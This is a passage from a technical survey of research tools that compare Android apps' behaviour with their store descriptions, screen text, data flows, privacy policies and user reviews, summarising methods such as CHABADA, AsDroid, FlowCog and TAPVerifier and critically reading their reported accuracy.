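Kuznetsov, Gorla and colleagues (2014), in *Mining Android Apps for Anomalies*, kept the clusters but changed how CHABADA looks for outliers. They first gave rare functions more weight, setting each function's weight to log(*N* / *df*), where *N* is the number of apps in the cluster and *df* the number that call the function. In a cluster of 580 apps, a function that 500 apps call has a weight of about 0.15 (using natural logarithms), while one that only five call has a weight of 4.75.

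CHABADA then scores each app by its average distance from the five most similar apps in its cluster, so it can show which functions set an app apart. The official app of the New York Jets, an American football team, stood out among sports apps mainly because it could monitor the GPS, switch the Wi-Fi on and off, send text messages and run system commands.

Scores from different clusters are not comparable, so the researchers converted them to probabilities:

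P(s) = max{0, erf((s − µ) / (√2 · σ))}

Here *s* is the app's score, µ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in its cluster, and erf is the error function, which is used to calculate probabilities under the bell curve. An app one standard deviation above the mean gets a probability of 0.68, and an app at or below the mean gets 0. CHABADA reports every app with a probability above zero, which means every app whose score is above its cluster's mean.

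The biggest change to the malware test was to remove these outliers before training, so that they would not distort what counted as normal behaviour. With the other settings unchanged, this raised the share of malware caught from 60.9% to 75.2% and the share of benign apps flagged from 13% to 15%. The researchers recommended two final settings. One caught 73.7% of the malware and flagged 11% of benign apps, and the other caught 81% and flagged 19%. If malware were as common as in the first test, about 34% of the apps flagged under the first setting would be malware, and about 25% under the second.

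The false alarm rates are not directly comparable with the original 16%, because Kuznetsov and colleagues removed the outliers from the benign apps used for testing as well as from those used for training. This took out the apps most likely to cause false alarms. They put the removed apps in a "grey area", suspicious but unclassified, and did not say how many there were. Apps like SoundCloud and the poker games would probably end up there.

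The models of normal behaviour also varied in quality between clusters. Some clusters had a few clear outliers, but others, including religious wallpapers, had so many high outlier scores that the researchers doubted they had a proper model of normal behaviour for them. They planned to improve the clustering and to record what apps do while running. Members of the group later studied data flows and individual app screens.

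### Retests on other apps

In *Revisiting Android App Categorization* (2023), Alecci, Bissyandé and their colleagues tested how much improving the clusters would help. They sorted 5,000 benign apps by hand into 50 classes, such as calculators, keyboards and weather apps, and measured how closely automatic groupings matched. On their scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance, CHABADA's original method scored about 0.69. A new method scored 0.91 and put SlideIT with the other keyboards. It used an OpenAI language model to turn each description into a list of 1,536 numbers, then grouped the lists with k-means.

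They then rebuilt CHABADA with each grouping, trained it on 4,500 of the apps, and tested it on the other 500 and on 500 malicious apps that had been on Google's store.

| Grouping | Malware caught | Benign apps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original topics and clusters | 19.6% | 13.6% |
| Language model | 30.8% | 8.0% |

The better grouping helped, but even with nearly perfect groups CHABADA missed 69% of the malware, so misplaced apps like SlideIT explain only part of its errors. The original version caught malware only slightly more often than it flagged benign apps. It did much better in 2014, when it caught 56% of the malware and flagged 16% of the benign apps. This may be because the malware in the 2014 test had descriptions borrowed from other apps, while the malware in the retest had its own. Alecci and Bissyandé used the 2014 classifier without the later improvements, so the retest does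 not show how the improved version would have done.

CHABADA can also flag apps for harmless differences when the collection is small. *A First Look at Android Applications in Google Play related to Covid-19* (2020) applied it to 78 apps about the pandemic, and the outliers generally differed from their peers only in functions such as playing media or making the phone vibrate.

Descriptions also disappear. Shamsujjoha, Grundy and colleagues (2021), in *Checking App Behavior Against App Descriptions: What If There are No App Descriptions?*, could not obtain copies of 6,527 apps from the 2014 study. London Restaurants had left Google's store, but a copy survived in a research archive. The researchers built a tool that groups apps by the words in their code, text and images, and it classified London Restaurants as a restaurant app and not malware. This does not contradict the 2014 finding, because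 the tool analysed the app's words and not what the app did with the user's phone number.

### Similar apps as a standard for permissions

Jana, Erlingsson and Ion (2015), in *Apples and Oranges*, compared similar apps to look for over-privilege instead of malware. They argued that this requires better groups of apps. A malware detector can work with a cluster of unrelated benign apps as long as malicious apps differ from all of them, but judging whether an app needs a permission means comparing it with apps that do the same job.

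They tried LDA on 44,000 extensions for Google's Chrome browser and rejected it. Some of its topics matched real functions, but one consisted of words such as "page", "click", "search" and "button", and the extensions under it ranged from productivity tools to web development tools. They used the store's categories and lists of related items instead.

They also avoided the one-class classifier, because its decisions are hard to explain to a developer. Under their own rule, a permission is unexpected if fewer than 5% of an Android app's peers use it (10% for Chrome extensions), and the app's score is the number of unexpected sensitive permissions it uses. The honest poker games would score zero, since an app gains points only for what it uses, but SoundCloud could still score a point for the microphone.

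Comparing similar products can also show that a job needs less access than its usual implementation uses. Among five PDF readers for Chrome, two had no unexpected permissions and two had three each. One of the readers with three served advertisements using a permission to intercept web traffic, though it could have served them with less access.

Google adopted the idea for its app store. Pelikan, Hogben and Erlingsson (2017), in *Identifying Intrusive Mobile Apps Using Peer Group Analysis*, gave the example of colouring-book apps. Most do not need the user's precise location, so one that asks for it deserves a closer look from Google's security and privacy staff.

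From August 2017, Google also warned developers directly. *Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps* (Peddinti, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that selects 150 to 200 peers for each app, using its description, name and category and the other apps that users click on when they view it. Google employees rated the similarity of the chosen peers from 1 (not related) to 4 (nearly identical). Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the ratings averaged 0.81 for the new method and 0.51 for LDA on descriptions alone.

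The system warned a developer if fewer than 1% of an app's peers requested one of its permissions, a limit that Google raised to 3% in September 2018. By February 2019 it had issued warnings about 28,446 permissions in 19,215 apps. Developers later removed at least one permission from 59% of these apps, but they removed only 20% of the permissions named in the warnings. The removal rate was 65% for access to the list of accounts and 7% for the camera.

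Some of these removals would have happened anyway. Among apps with similarly unusual permissions whose developers did not receive the warnings, 45% also removed at least one. The warnings' effect may therefore have been closer to 14 percentage points than 59, and even this estimate is uncertain because Google did not assign apps to the two groups at random.

Google left the decision to the developer. As Google (2020) explained, a developer may have "a feature unlike all of its peers", which is SoundCloud's situation. A mistaken warning that only the developer sees also does much less harm than a mistaken public label of "suspicious" would.

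The system built by Peddinti and colleagues warns only about permissions that fewer than 3% of an app's peers request, so it misses any needless permission that 3% or more request. If 10% of flashlight apps asked for the user's location without needing it, none of them would get a warning. Peddinti and colleagues acknowledged this problem for permissions that more than 97% of peers request. They thought it more promising to observe what apps do while they run when a whole group requests a permission needlessly.

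## Checking single screens, data flows and purposes, from 2014

WHYPER and AutoCog give one verdict for each permission an app requests, and CHABADA gives one for the whole app. An app can therefore use data properly in one place, misuse it in another, and still pass. From 2014, researchers began to judge smaller units: single screens, the paths that data takes through an app's code, and the purposes for which the code uses it.

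### The text around a button

*AsDroid* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) is based on the idea that users form their expectations from what is on the screen. If a button for changing the background colour sends a text message, the message is suspect, regardless of the store description. The tool checks for text messages, phone calls, web requests and software installation, but not for reads of the user's location.

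AsDroid finds each call of these kinds in an app's code and traces it back to the function that started it, usually one that runs when the user taps a button or opens a screen. It collects the text on the button and the surrounding dialog or screen, then checks it against a dictionary of words associated with each behaviour. In Qiyu, a social networking app, a button read "One-Click Register & Login". Tapping it normally opened a web connection, but under some conditions it sent a text message without telling the user. "Register" and "login" go with web requests but not with text messages, so AsDroid reported the message.

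The researchers built the dictionary from half of the apps they took from ordinary stores. For each behaviour, an algorithm picked a small set of words and word pairs that covered all the cases. "Send" with "SMS" covered half of the texting cases, and "invite" with "friend" another 19%. The algorithm also picked "OK" and "register", which came from malware among the training apps, and the researchers had to remove them by hand.

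AsDroid does not flag behaviour that the user can see afterwards. A text message is acceptable if the app saves a copy among the user's messages, and a web request is acceptable if the app displays what it downloads, even if that is an advertisement. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that a malicious developer who knew the rule could fake a connection between the app's behaviour and what the user sees.

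AsDroid was tested on 182 apps, 96 from a collection of suspected malware and the rest from Google Play and a Chinese store. All had permission to send texts, make calls or install software. AsDroid reported hidden behaviour in 113 apps, 28 of them wrongly, and missed it in 11 others, for a precision of 75% and a recall of 89%. More than half of the sample really did something hidden, so precision would probably be lower in an ordinary store. The apps that supplied the dictionary were also in the test. AsDroid was much more accurate on texts, where 5 of the 105 program calls it reported were false alarms, than on web requests, where 54 of 218 were. Most of the false alarms on web requests came from advertising libraries that saved an advertisement to a file before showing it, a step AsDroid could not follow.

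The method can catch malware that handles no private data. In iCalendar, a calendar app infected with malicious code, tapping the screen changed the background picture. The app counted these changes and, when the count reached five, also texted a premium-rate service. The background picture had no text, so nothing on the screen indicated that tapping it could send a message.

CHABADA's developers also went on to check single screen elements. *Detecting Behavior Anomalies in Graphical User Interfaces* (Avdiienko, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2017) presented BACKSTAGE, which recorded the text and the sensitive functions behind each element in thousands of apps. It then searched for elements whose functions were unusual for their text, and identified misleading ones with 73% accuracy. *Analyzing the User Interface of Android Apps* (2018) gives the example of a button labelled "upload picture" that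 also leaks the user's location.

### Watching the app run

AsDroid and BACKSTAGE read an app's code without running it. Liu, He and colleagues (2020), in *Correlating UI Contexts with Sensitive API Calls*, objected that some of the text on a screen does not exist until the app runs, and that reflection can hide calls. Their tool, APICOG, therefore operates the app automatically and records each sensitive API call together with the screen that is open. It extracts pairs of an action and a thing from the screenshot, the screen's layout, the store description and the API's official documentation. A classifier trained on labelled examples then decides whether the app's text justifies the call. In one example, an app reads the phone's last known location on a screen that yields pairs such as ⟨boost, battery⟩.

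The training and test data came from 1,500 malicious apps and 1,625 apps from F-Droid, a store for open-source apps. In *APIMind*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2023) retested APICOG on 2,178 pairs of a screen and a call that they had labelled by hand, from 121 apps in the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi's store. APICOG judged 92.4% of the pairs correctly. The precision and recall they report imply that about three quarters of the pairs had the same label, so always giving that label would have scored about 75%.

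APICOG analyzed only the screen open at the moment of the call, so it could miss an explanation given on an earlier screen. One reading app asked users to let it collect device identifiers for account security and statistics. After they agreed, it collected the identifiers while showing a list of popular books. APICOG reported a mismatch because a list of books does not explain why the app would need device identifiers. APIMind, built by Zhang's group, also uses the text of the preceding screen, which raised accuracy to 96.1%. It uses only one earlier screen, to keep out irrelevant text, so it would miss an explanation given two screens before.

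Checking each screen can also catch an app that uses a permission beyond its stated purpose. The My Bentley app asked for the user's location for navigation, and the user agreed to share it while using the app. The app then read the location on another screen that didn't need it.

Zhang and colleagues ran APIMind on 1,013 further apps and found at least one mismatch in 82.8% of them. They sent 40 of these apps to a Chinese government task force on personal information. The task force confirmed violations in 29, only eight of them severe, and the other 11 had fixed their problems in a newer version. This is good evidence that APIMind's reports were mostly right.

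### From a source to a sink

A screen check shows that an app read some data but not what the app did with it. To find that out, a tool has to follow the data flow, the path from the function that reads the data (the source) to the function that sends it out of the app (the sink). FlowDroid, a widely used tool, lists such flows by analysing an app's code.

*Mining Apps for Abnormal Usage of Sensitive Data* (2015), by CHABADA's developers, presents MUDFLOW, which uses data flows but no text. MUDFLOW learned from 2,866 benign apps where each kind of sensitive data normally goes, and it identified 86.4% of new malware by its unusual flows. Like CHABADA, it tests whether behaviour is common, so it cannot show whether anyone explained a flow to the user. Avdiienko's thesis later combined the analysis of sensitive data and of screen elements in a framework named SAFAND.

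*FlowCog* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2018) examines whether an app explains each of its data flows. Its running example is S3 World Phone, an app for international calls. When the registration screen opens, the app reads the phone's number and puts it into the form. When the user taps Submit, the app sends the number to its server. FlowDroid reports this as a flow from the function that reads the phone number to the function that makes a web request.

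FlowCog then searches the code for the activation events and guarding conditions that control the flow. Activation events trigger the flow, and here they are the opening of the screen and the tap on Submit. Guarding conditions are tests in the code that can stop it. S3 World Phone requires a strong enough password and keeps the Submit button disabled while the user name is empty. FlowCog traces these events and conditions back to the Submit button, the password field and the user name field on the screen.

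It collects the text of those elements and the others in the same layout, including a tip about registering with a mobile number. It reads words in images with text recognition, sends images without words to Google's image search to find out what they show, and uses a hand-made list to recognise components such as maps. It also adds the app's store description.

To decide whether all this text explains the flow, FlowCog turns it into pairs of an action and a thing, and does the same with the documentation of the source and the sink. One part of the classifier learned from labelled flows which words go with which kinds of flow. The other measures how close the two sets of pairs are in meaning, using word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways. FlowCog combines the two scores. By itself, the learned part classified 88.3% of flows correctly, but only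 65.5% of a rare kind, calendar data sent by text message. The similarity part needs no training examples of a flow, but it classified only 79.3% correctly.

### What the 90.1% counts

Pan's group collected 4,500 random apps from Google Play and 1,500 malicious ones, and ran FlowDroid on each with a 20-minute limit. It finished on 1,885 apps and found 2,342 flows in 616 of them. Three graduate students installed the apps and judged whether each flow was explained, which took about 150 hours. They judged 1,363 flows explained and 979 unexplained.

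The researchers trained FlowCog on the flows from half of the apps and tested it on the remaining 1,242 flows. A positive is a flow that FlowCog classifies as explained.

| | FlowCog: explained | FlowCog: unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Students: explained | 664 | 49 |
| Students: unexplained | 73 | 456 |

FlowCog's precision is 90.1% (664 of 737) and its recall is 93.1% (664 of 713). Someone looking for privacy leaks would care more about the bottom row, where FlowCog classified 73 of the 529 unexplained flows (14%) as explained.

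FlowCog's accuracy also varied by type of data. It classified 96.2% of the 443 test flows of login details correctly, and without those flows its overall accuracy would fall from 90.2% to about 87%. For location, it classified 79.2% of 173 flows correctly and accepted 16 of the 89 that were unexplained. Pan and colleagues attributed the lower accuracy to the many ways apps refer to location, such as "map" or "local weather", whereas a phone number is usually called a phone number.

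The most useful result is a comparison of different sources of text.

| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Store description | 81.0% |
| Screen text connected to the flow | 82.5% |
| Description and screen text connected to any flow in the app | 82.2% |
| Description and screen text connected to this flow | 90.2% |

Adding screen text to the description improved FlowCog's results by nine points when it used the right screens. The gain was only one point when it pooled the text from all screens, because an explanation of one flow then seemed to explain the others.

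FlowCog accepted a location flow in Home of Ocarina, a company's official app. The app's description didn't mention location, but the app sent the user's location only after the user tapped a button marked "Map" that led to the company's headquarters. FlowCog rejected the flow in Digital Clock Disc Widget, which sent the location and device identifier as soon as it opened, when the screen showed only text about clocks. An explained flow can still be harmful. FlowCog accepted the flow in SMS Irritate, a malicious app for flooding someone else's phone with messages, because the text on its screen described the flooding.

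The students agreed on the label for each of the 2,342 flows, which Pan and colleagues took as a sign that people hardly differ on such questions. In the journal version, however, Du, Pan and colleagues call the judgment very subjective and list inconsistent labelling standards among the method's problems.

Du and colleagues also found that the original classifier's accuracy fell to 71.0% on a larger collection of 52,221 flows that they gathered from English and Chinese apps. This was partly because the similarity scores of explained and unexplained flows drew closer together as the amount of text grew. A new neural network classifier reached 95.4%, but that figure is hard to compare with the old 90.2% because the labelling method had also changed. To label so many flows in three months, the researchers had rated the sensitivity of individual actions, such as posting data, and derived the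 labels from rules about which actions had to appear on both sides. The neural network received the same kind of action phrases as input, so it may have succeeded partly by learning the rules.

### Purposes from names in the code

These tools test whether some text accounts for an access, but they don't identify its purpose. In *Using Text Mining to Infer the Purpose of Permission Use in Mobile Apps*, Wang, Hong and Guo (2015) tried to infer the purpose from the app's code. Earlier researchers had done this for third-party libraries, where it is fairly easy. If an advertising library reads the location, the purpose is advertising. Wang's group worked on the code that an app's developers write themselves.

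Programmers usually give functions and variables descriptive names, and these names often survive in the finished app. A function named `showNearbyCafes` yields the words "show", "nearby" and "cafe", which suggest a search for places. The researchers split names into words in this way, weighted the words so that rare ones counted for more, and added features such as which Android functions the code called. They then trained classifiers on examples that people had labelled with one of ten purposes for each permission:

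- **Location:** searching for nearby places, customisation by location, transport information, recording, maps and navigation, social networking by location, geotagging, faking a location, alerts and reminders, and games.
- **Contacts:** backup and synchronisation, managing contacts, blacklists, calls and texts, customisation by contact, email, finding friends, recording, fake calls and texts, and reminders.

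The accuracy was about 85% for location and 94% for contacts, which is high for a choice among ten categories. The words alone were enough for good results. But names are much weaker evidence of purpose than the plans Tschantz and colleagues used to define it, because a developer can name a function anything. Many developers also run their code through an obfuscator, a program that replaces the names with meaningless ones. In Qiyu, the function that sent the hidden text message was named `C`, in a class named `AK`, and these names would have been almost useless to Wang's classifier.

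### One location, two uses

Suppose a weather app has a screen titled "Rain near you". When the screen opens, the app sends the user's location to its own server and displays a map of the rain. An advertising library in the app also sends the location to an advertiser. The store description promises local forecasts, which justifies the location permission, so a check on the whole app finds nothing wrong.

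Whether the finer methods can tell the two uses apart depends on how the developer wrote the app. The library might read the location itself, either when the user opens the settings screen or while the rain map is open. Or the app might read the location once, for the map, and pass a copy to the library.

| Unit checked | Library reads it on the settings screen | Library reads it on the map screen | App reads it once and shares it |
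|---|---|---|---|
| Whole app | No | No | No |
| Screen (APICOG) | Yes | No | No |
| Data flow (FlowCog, 2018) | Yes | No | No |
| Purpose (library or names) | Yes | Yes | No |

APICOG would probably reject the location read on the settings screen, because nothing there concerns location. On the map screen, both reads involve the same function and the same text, so APICOG would have to accept both or reject both. AsDroid would not help in any of the three cases, because it ignores location reads and accepts the web request if the advertisement appears on screen.

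FlowCog would do better than APICOG if the advertising library read the location on the map screen but sent it only from a later one, since the text connected to the two flows would then differ. But if both flows start when the map screen opens and use the same function to make the web request, FlowCog's classifier receives identical inputs for both. FlowCog finds two flows but cannot distinguish them, because it treats the internet as a single sink whether the server belongs to the weather service or an advertiser. The journal version also uses the names of functions along each flow, which might reveal the advertising library if they are readable.

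A purpose check would recognise the library's own reads, even on the map screen. It fails when the app reads the location once, in its map code, because that read is labelled "maps and navigation". It also doesn't show whether the user knew, since the correct label would still be "advertising" if the app had asked for consent on a full-screen notice.

To tell apart the two uses in the last column, a tool would have to follow both copies of the location and identify the companies that receive them. *FlowIntent* describes a tool that examines network traffic, which includes each transmission's destination address. The tool detected illegitimate location transmissions with about 91% accuracy on 1,002 instances from a collection of more than 20,000 apps.

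### Unfinished analyses and missing text

The FlowCog study produced no result for most of its apps because FlowDroid finished analysing only 31% of them within 20 minutes. Running it for four hours on a small sample of the rest did not help. In the later study it finished on 39% of 20,000 apps, and most of those larger than 100 megabytes ran out of time. The accuracy figures therefore apply only to apps simple enough to analyse. AsDroid was faster, taking under three minutes for about 93% of its apps, though three apps needed more than half an hour.

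Tools that examine code also miss behavior in the parts they cannot analyze. FlowCog does not cover JavaScript or native code (code written in languages such as C and compiled for the phone's processor). AsDroid detected four hidden installations and missed seven, mostly because it could not trace some indirect calls.

Running the app avoids these problems but reveals only the behaviour that the test happens to trigger. Zhang's group tested each app for 20 minutes with a program that learned which buttons were likely to lead to sensitive calls. It triggered an average of 2,137 such calls across the 121 test apps, while a general testing program triggered 1,442. It still missed some calls that other programs found. The test would also miss a text that an app sent only at night or only after the user had owned it for a week.

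Text was easier to recover than the code paths. In a check of 68 flows from 20 apps, FlowCog found 604 of the 625 pieces of text that a person saw on the screen. The apps loaded 11 of the 21 missed pieces while running.

Some behaviour has no screen. About a tenth of the functions in which Huang and colleagues found calls of interest responded to outside events or timers, and these usually had no text to compare with their behaviour. AsDroid treats a lack of text as a mismatch. But an email app is expected to check for new messages in the background, and the only text that explains this may be its store description.

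## What descriptions leave out, and tests of other texts and newer language models, 2015–2021

When a tool finds no explanation for a permission, it may have misread the description, as WHYPER did with the candle game, or the description may not contain an explanation. Better language processing can fix only the first problem. From 2015, some researchers worked on it by replacing parsers and phrase lists with neural networks, programs that learn patterns from large numbers of examples. Others worked on the second problem by analyzing other texts along with the description.

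### Reasons for silence

Watanabe and Mori (2014), in *Understanding the consistency between words and actions for Android apps*, asked how many descriptions tell users about an app's use of sensitive resources, and why the others don't. Their tool, ACODE, first checks the app's code for a declared permission, functions that use it, and calls that reach those functions. It then sorts descriptions by whether they mention the resource, using keywords ranked by a measure borrowed from document search (*Android Security using NLP Techniques*). ACODE did about as well as WHYPER, and because it needs no labeled descriptions, it can handle very large collections in several languages.

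The full study was Watanabe, Akiyama and colleagues, in *Understanding the Inconsistencies between Text Descriptions and the Use of Privacy-sensitive Resources* (2015). It covered 200,000 apps from Google's store and others, and found four main factors behind the mismatches:

- Services and frameworks for building apps tend to add permissions and code that the app does not need.
- Some prolific developers publish many apps with the same kind of surplus.
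- Developers tend not to mention an app's secondary functions.
- Third-party libraries access sensitive resources.

Only the third factor is clearly one that a developer could fix by adding a sentence about a feature. In the first two, there may be no feature to describe, and a developer who used an app-building service may not know what the service added. A better parser would not help with any of the four. However, ACODE would also classify a description as not mentioning the access if it explained the access in words missing from the keyword list.

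In *Piecing Together App Behavior from Multiple Artifacts*, Kowalczyk, Memon and Cohen looked beyond the description for the missing information. For each of 14 popular free apps, their study, led from the University of Maryland, examined 16 kinds of artefact, including the description, screenshots, videos, user comments and code. One researcher listed every behaviour shown in each text, picture or video and worked out which permissions it would require. Vague wording counted in the developer's favour, so "Share with friends" covered both messaging and social media.

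Even so, seven of the 14 descriptions were incomplete. One, for a calculator app, promised no advertisements, but the app had them. Google allowed 4,000 characters, and 13 of the 14 descriptions had 317 words or fewer, roughly half of that, so lack of space was not the main cause.

Some of the missing information was elsewhere on the same store page. Google's 57-word description of Android Auto, its app for using a phone in a car, mentioned no particular function, but the video and the "What's New" notes showed navigation, text messages, phone calls and voice commands. Across the sample, about eight behaviours appeared in videos and screenshots but not in descriptions, so a program that reads only descriptions would miss them.

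HealthTap, an app for consulting doctors, had the longest description, at 622 words, and it accounted for all 22 permissions the app requested. But the app's code also used the user's location to send local marketing, which even a perfect comparison of the description with the requested permissions would have missed.

The permission lists were incomplete too. Ten of the 14 apps could reach protected functions through other apps, without holding the permissions themselves. Paint for Kids took photographs by opening the phone's camera app. Kids Puzzle – Vehicles contained advertising code that could open the phone's dial pad with a number already filled in, so a child only had to press the call button. Comparing an app's description with its permissions would miss such access, because it appears in neither.

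Fourteen apps are too few to estimate a rate for the whole store, and one person made the judgments. But Kowalczyk and colleagues chose apps they expected to be better documented than most.

### Privacy policies and code as extra evidence

In *Revisiting the Description-to-Behavior Fidelity in Android applications* (2016), Yu, Luo and colleagues argued for looking in the privacy policy for what a description leaves out. Their program, TAPVerifier, takes AutoCog's alerts about permissions that a description does not explain and tries to clear each one with evidence from the app's privacy policy, its code, or the privacy policies of the libraries it contains.

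Privacy policies suit automated analysis because many of their sentences follow the same patterns. Yu's group collected 109 verbs, such as "collect", "store" and "share", and wrote nine sentence patterns around them, including "we collect X" and "you allow us to access X". TAPVerifier parses each sentence, matches it to a pattern and extracts X. It also checks for negative words to distinguish statements that an app collects information from statements that it will not. It then measures how close X is in meaning to the resource behind the permission, using the same Wikipedia method as AutoCog. On 100 policies, it identified sentences about collected information with 98.2% precision and 97.7% recall.

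One exercise app requested the user's precise location, and AutoCog raised an alert because it found nothing in the description to explain the request. TAPVerifier cleared the alert because the app's privacy policy listed location among the data the developer might collect. TAPVerifier also cleared an alert for another app that requested location, because that app called no function that used it.

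Yu's group tested the program on 1,197 randomly chosen apps. The table gives the number of AutoCog's alerts for each permission and the share that each kind of evidence removed.

| Permission | AutoCog alerts | Removed by app's policy | Removed by library policies | Removed by code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRITE_EXTERNAL_STORAGE | 582 | 18.7% | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| GET_ACCOUNTS | 463 | 6.3% | – | 50.5% |
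| ACCESS_COARSE_LOCATION | 243 | 21.0% | 62.5% | 22.6% |
| ACCESS_FINE_LOCATION | 203 | 19.7% | 65.5% | 19.2% |
| CAMERA | 201 | 15.0% | – | 40.8% |
| RECEIVE_BOOT_COMPLETED | 184 | none | – | 15.8% |
| READ_CONTACTS | 98 | 26.5% | 55.1% | 16.3% |
| RECORD_AUDIO | 89 | 5.6% | 1.1% | 27.0% |
| WRITE_SETTINGS | 74 | 8.1% | – | 52.7% |
| WRITE_CONTACTS | 53 | 32.1% | – | 11.3% |
| READ_CALENDAR | 31 | 19.4% | – | 45.2% |

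According to Yu and colleagues' summary, this removed 8.1% to 65.5% of existing systems' false alarms. That range mixes different kinds of evidence, and several figures in the table are below 8.1%. Across all eleven permissions, the apps' own policies removed 14% of the 2,221 alerts, library policies 17% and the code check 27%. Some alerts were removed by more than one kind of evidence, so more than two fifths remained after all three.

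The library figures are probably too high. Library policies removed 54 alerts about contacts, although the code analysis found no library using contacts in any of the 98 apps. They also removed 133 alerts about precise location, but the analysis found libraries using it in only 77 of those apps. The analysis may have missed some library calls, but Yu's group acknowledged that TAPVerifier does not check whether the library whose policy mentions the data is the one that uses it.

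It is also debatable whether these were false alarms. AutoCog flagged permissions that the descriptions did not explain, and finding an explanation in a privacy policy, as TAPVerifier did, did not make the descriptions any more complete. The 602 alerts that the code check removed were cases of over-privilege, which is itself a fault. Yu's group was looking for malware, so it made sense to ignore permissions an app never used.

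A privacy policy is also weaker evidence of need than a description. Developers gain by advertising features, but they lose nothing by listing more data in a policy than the app requires, and a policy that listed everything would clear every alert. Many apps had no policy to read. Every app in Yu's sample had one in English, but *Android Security using NLP Techniques* cites a 2019 survey in which only 50.5% of apps linked to one from their store page. Policies also conflict with the data safety labels on Google's store pages. Khatun et al. (2026) found that about a third of the disclosures disagreed and that more than 90% of apps had at least one inconsistency.

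### User reviews

Users sometimes mention what a developer leaves out. In one of 28 comments on Kids Puzzle – Vehicles, a user complained that advertisements made the app crash. That comment was the only mention of advertising on the app's store page.

Nguyen and colleagues (2019) studied how apps changed after such complaints. They trained a classifier to find reviews about security and privacy, looked for related changes between successive versions of each app's code, and matched the reviews to the updates. About 61% of the reviews led to such an update, according to Alecakir, Can and Sen, in *Attention* (2021). This suggests that the reviews contain real information about apps, though some of the updates might have come anyway. It does not show that reviews can explain why an app needs a permission.

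The SmartPI tool inferred permissions directly from reviews by grouping those about an app's functions into one cluster per permission. It did slightly better than AutoCog.

Alecakir, Kabukcu and colleagues, in *Discovering Inconsistencies between Requested Permissions and Application Metadata by using Deep Learning*, added reviews as input to a neural network trained on descriptions. If the network detected no sign of a permission in a description, it also processed the three most useful reviews. The researchers measured performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

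| Permission | Description only | With reviews |
|---|---|---|
| READ_CONTACTS | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| RECORD_AUDIO | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Storage | 0.65 | 0.51 |

Adding reviews improved the network's predictions for two permissions but made those for the third no better than guessing. Without reviews, the network was barely better than guessing on contacts and no better on the microphone, which the researchers attributed to the small number of descriptions available for training. Because the network started out so weak, the test gives little evidence of how much reviews could improve a good tool.

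### Networks trained on declared permissions

Feichtner and Gruber (2020), in *Understanding Privacy Awareness in Android App Descriptions Using Deep Learning*, collected 77,758 English app descriptions. They used the permissions in each app's manifest as labels instead of labelling by hand, and sorted them into Android's nine groups of dangerous permissions. A positive here is a prediction that the app requests a permission in the group.

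Their program is a convolutional neural network. Like FlowCog, it turns each word into a word vector. It then slides 3,072 filters over the text, each covering one, two or three words, and keeps each filter's strongest response. Further layers combine these responses into a score for each permission group. Because the filters scan the whole text, the network can combine clues from different sentences, unlike a tool that analyzes one sentence at a time.

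Feichtner and Gruber held back 1,000 apps for testing.

| Permission group | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 93% | 76% |
| Microphone | 83% | 64% |
| SMS | 83% | 52% |
| Location | 82% | 56% |
| Contacts | 80% | 65% |
| Phone | 73% | 68% |
| Camera | 71% | 56% |
| Call log | 70% | 44% |
| Calendar | 55% | 24% |
| Average | 77% | 56% |

The reported precision range of 71% to 93% leaves out the call log and the calendar. The figure for storage is less impressive than it looks, because at least 699 of the 1,000 test apps requested storage. A program that predicted storage for every app would have been right at least 69.9% of the time.

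These figures are not comparable with AutoCog's. Qu's group asked people whether a description explained a permission, so a tool was correct if it found nothing in a description that didn't mention the permission. Feichtner and Gruber's labels record whether the app requested the permission, so the same result counts as a miss if it did. Under these labels, someone who perfectly identified the explained permissions, and no others, would have a recall equal to the share of descriptions that explain them. In AutoCog's sample that share was 64% for the microphone and 49% for the camera, and the network's recall was 64% and 56%. The two studies used different apps, so the close match may be partly chance, but it suggests that many of the misses occurred because the descriptions didn't explain the permission.

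From the description of Snapchat, a photo messaging app, the network scored the camera permission at 90% and the microphone at 77%, but location at only 8% and SMS at 1%, although the app requested all four. Feichtner and Gruber found nothing in the description that pointed to location or SMS. AndroMedia, a video editor, requested location, phone and microphone access without explaining why, and the network scored these at 1%, 27% and 17% respectively.

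Where the network did better than a careful reader could, it was probably relying on patterns in which permissions apps in the store request. Its recall for storage was 76%, while AutoCog's readers found an explanation in only 39% of descriptions. It gave one food delivery app a score of 71% for storage, although the app's description contained no hint of it. Feichtner and Gruber attribute this to a pattern in which apps that request the camera often request storage too. Like AutoCog, the network also learns from developers' unnecessary requests.

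### Networks trained on human labels

AC-Net, which Feng and colleagues published in 2019, relies on human judgments. People labeled about 24,700 sentences from some 1,400 app descriptions for 11 permission groups. AC-Net is a recurrent neural network, which reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary, so its interpretation of "contact" can depend on the surrounding words.

Alecakir, Can and Sen built a similar network and added attention, a mechanism that learns how much weight to give each word. A second version weighs whole sentences and judges the full description. They compared the networks by PR-AUC, which averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect program scores 1, and random guessing scores the share of positives in the data, which was under 6% for sentences.

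| Permission | AC-Net, by sentence | Attention, by sentence | Sentence version, by description | Full-text version, by description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| READ_CONTACTS | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| RECORD_AUDIO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| READ_CALENDAR | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| CAMERA | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Storage | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| READ_CALL_LOG | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
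| GET_TASKS | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

Attention made little difference on single sentences. Reading the full text helped most with permissions that few descriptions mention, including GET_TASKS and call log access, which AutoCog's developers had set aside as "hidden".

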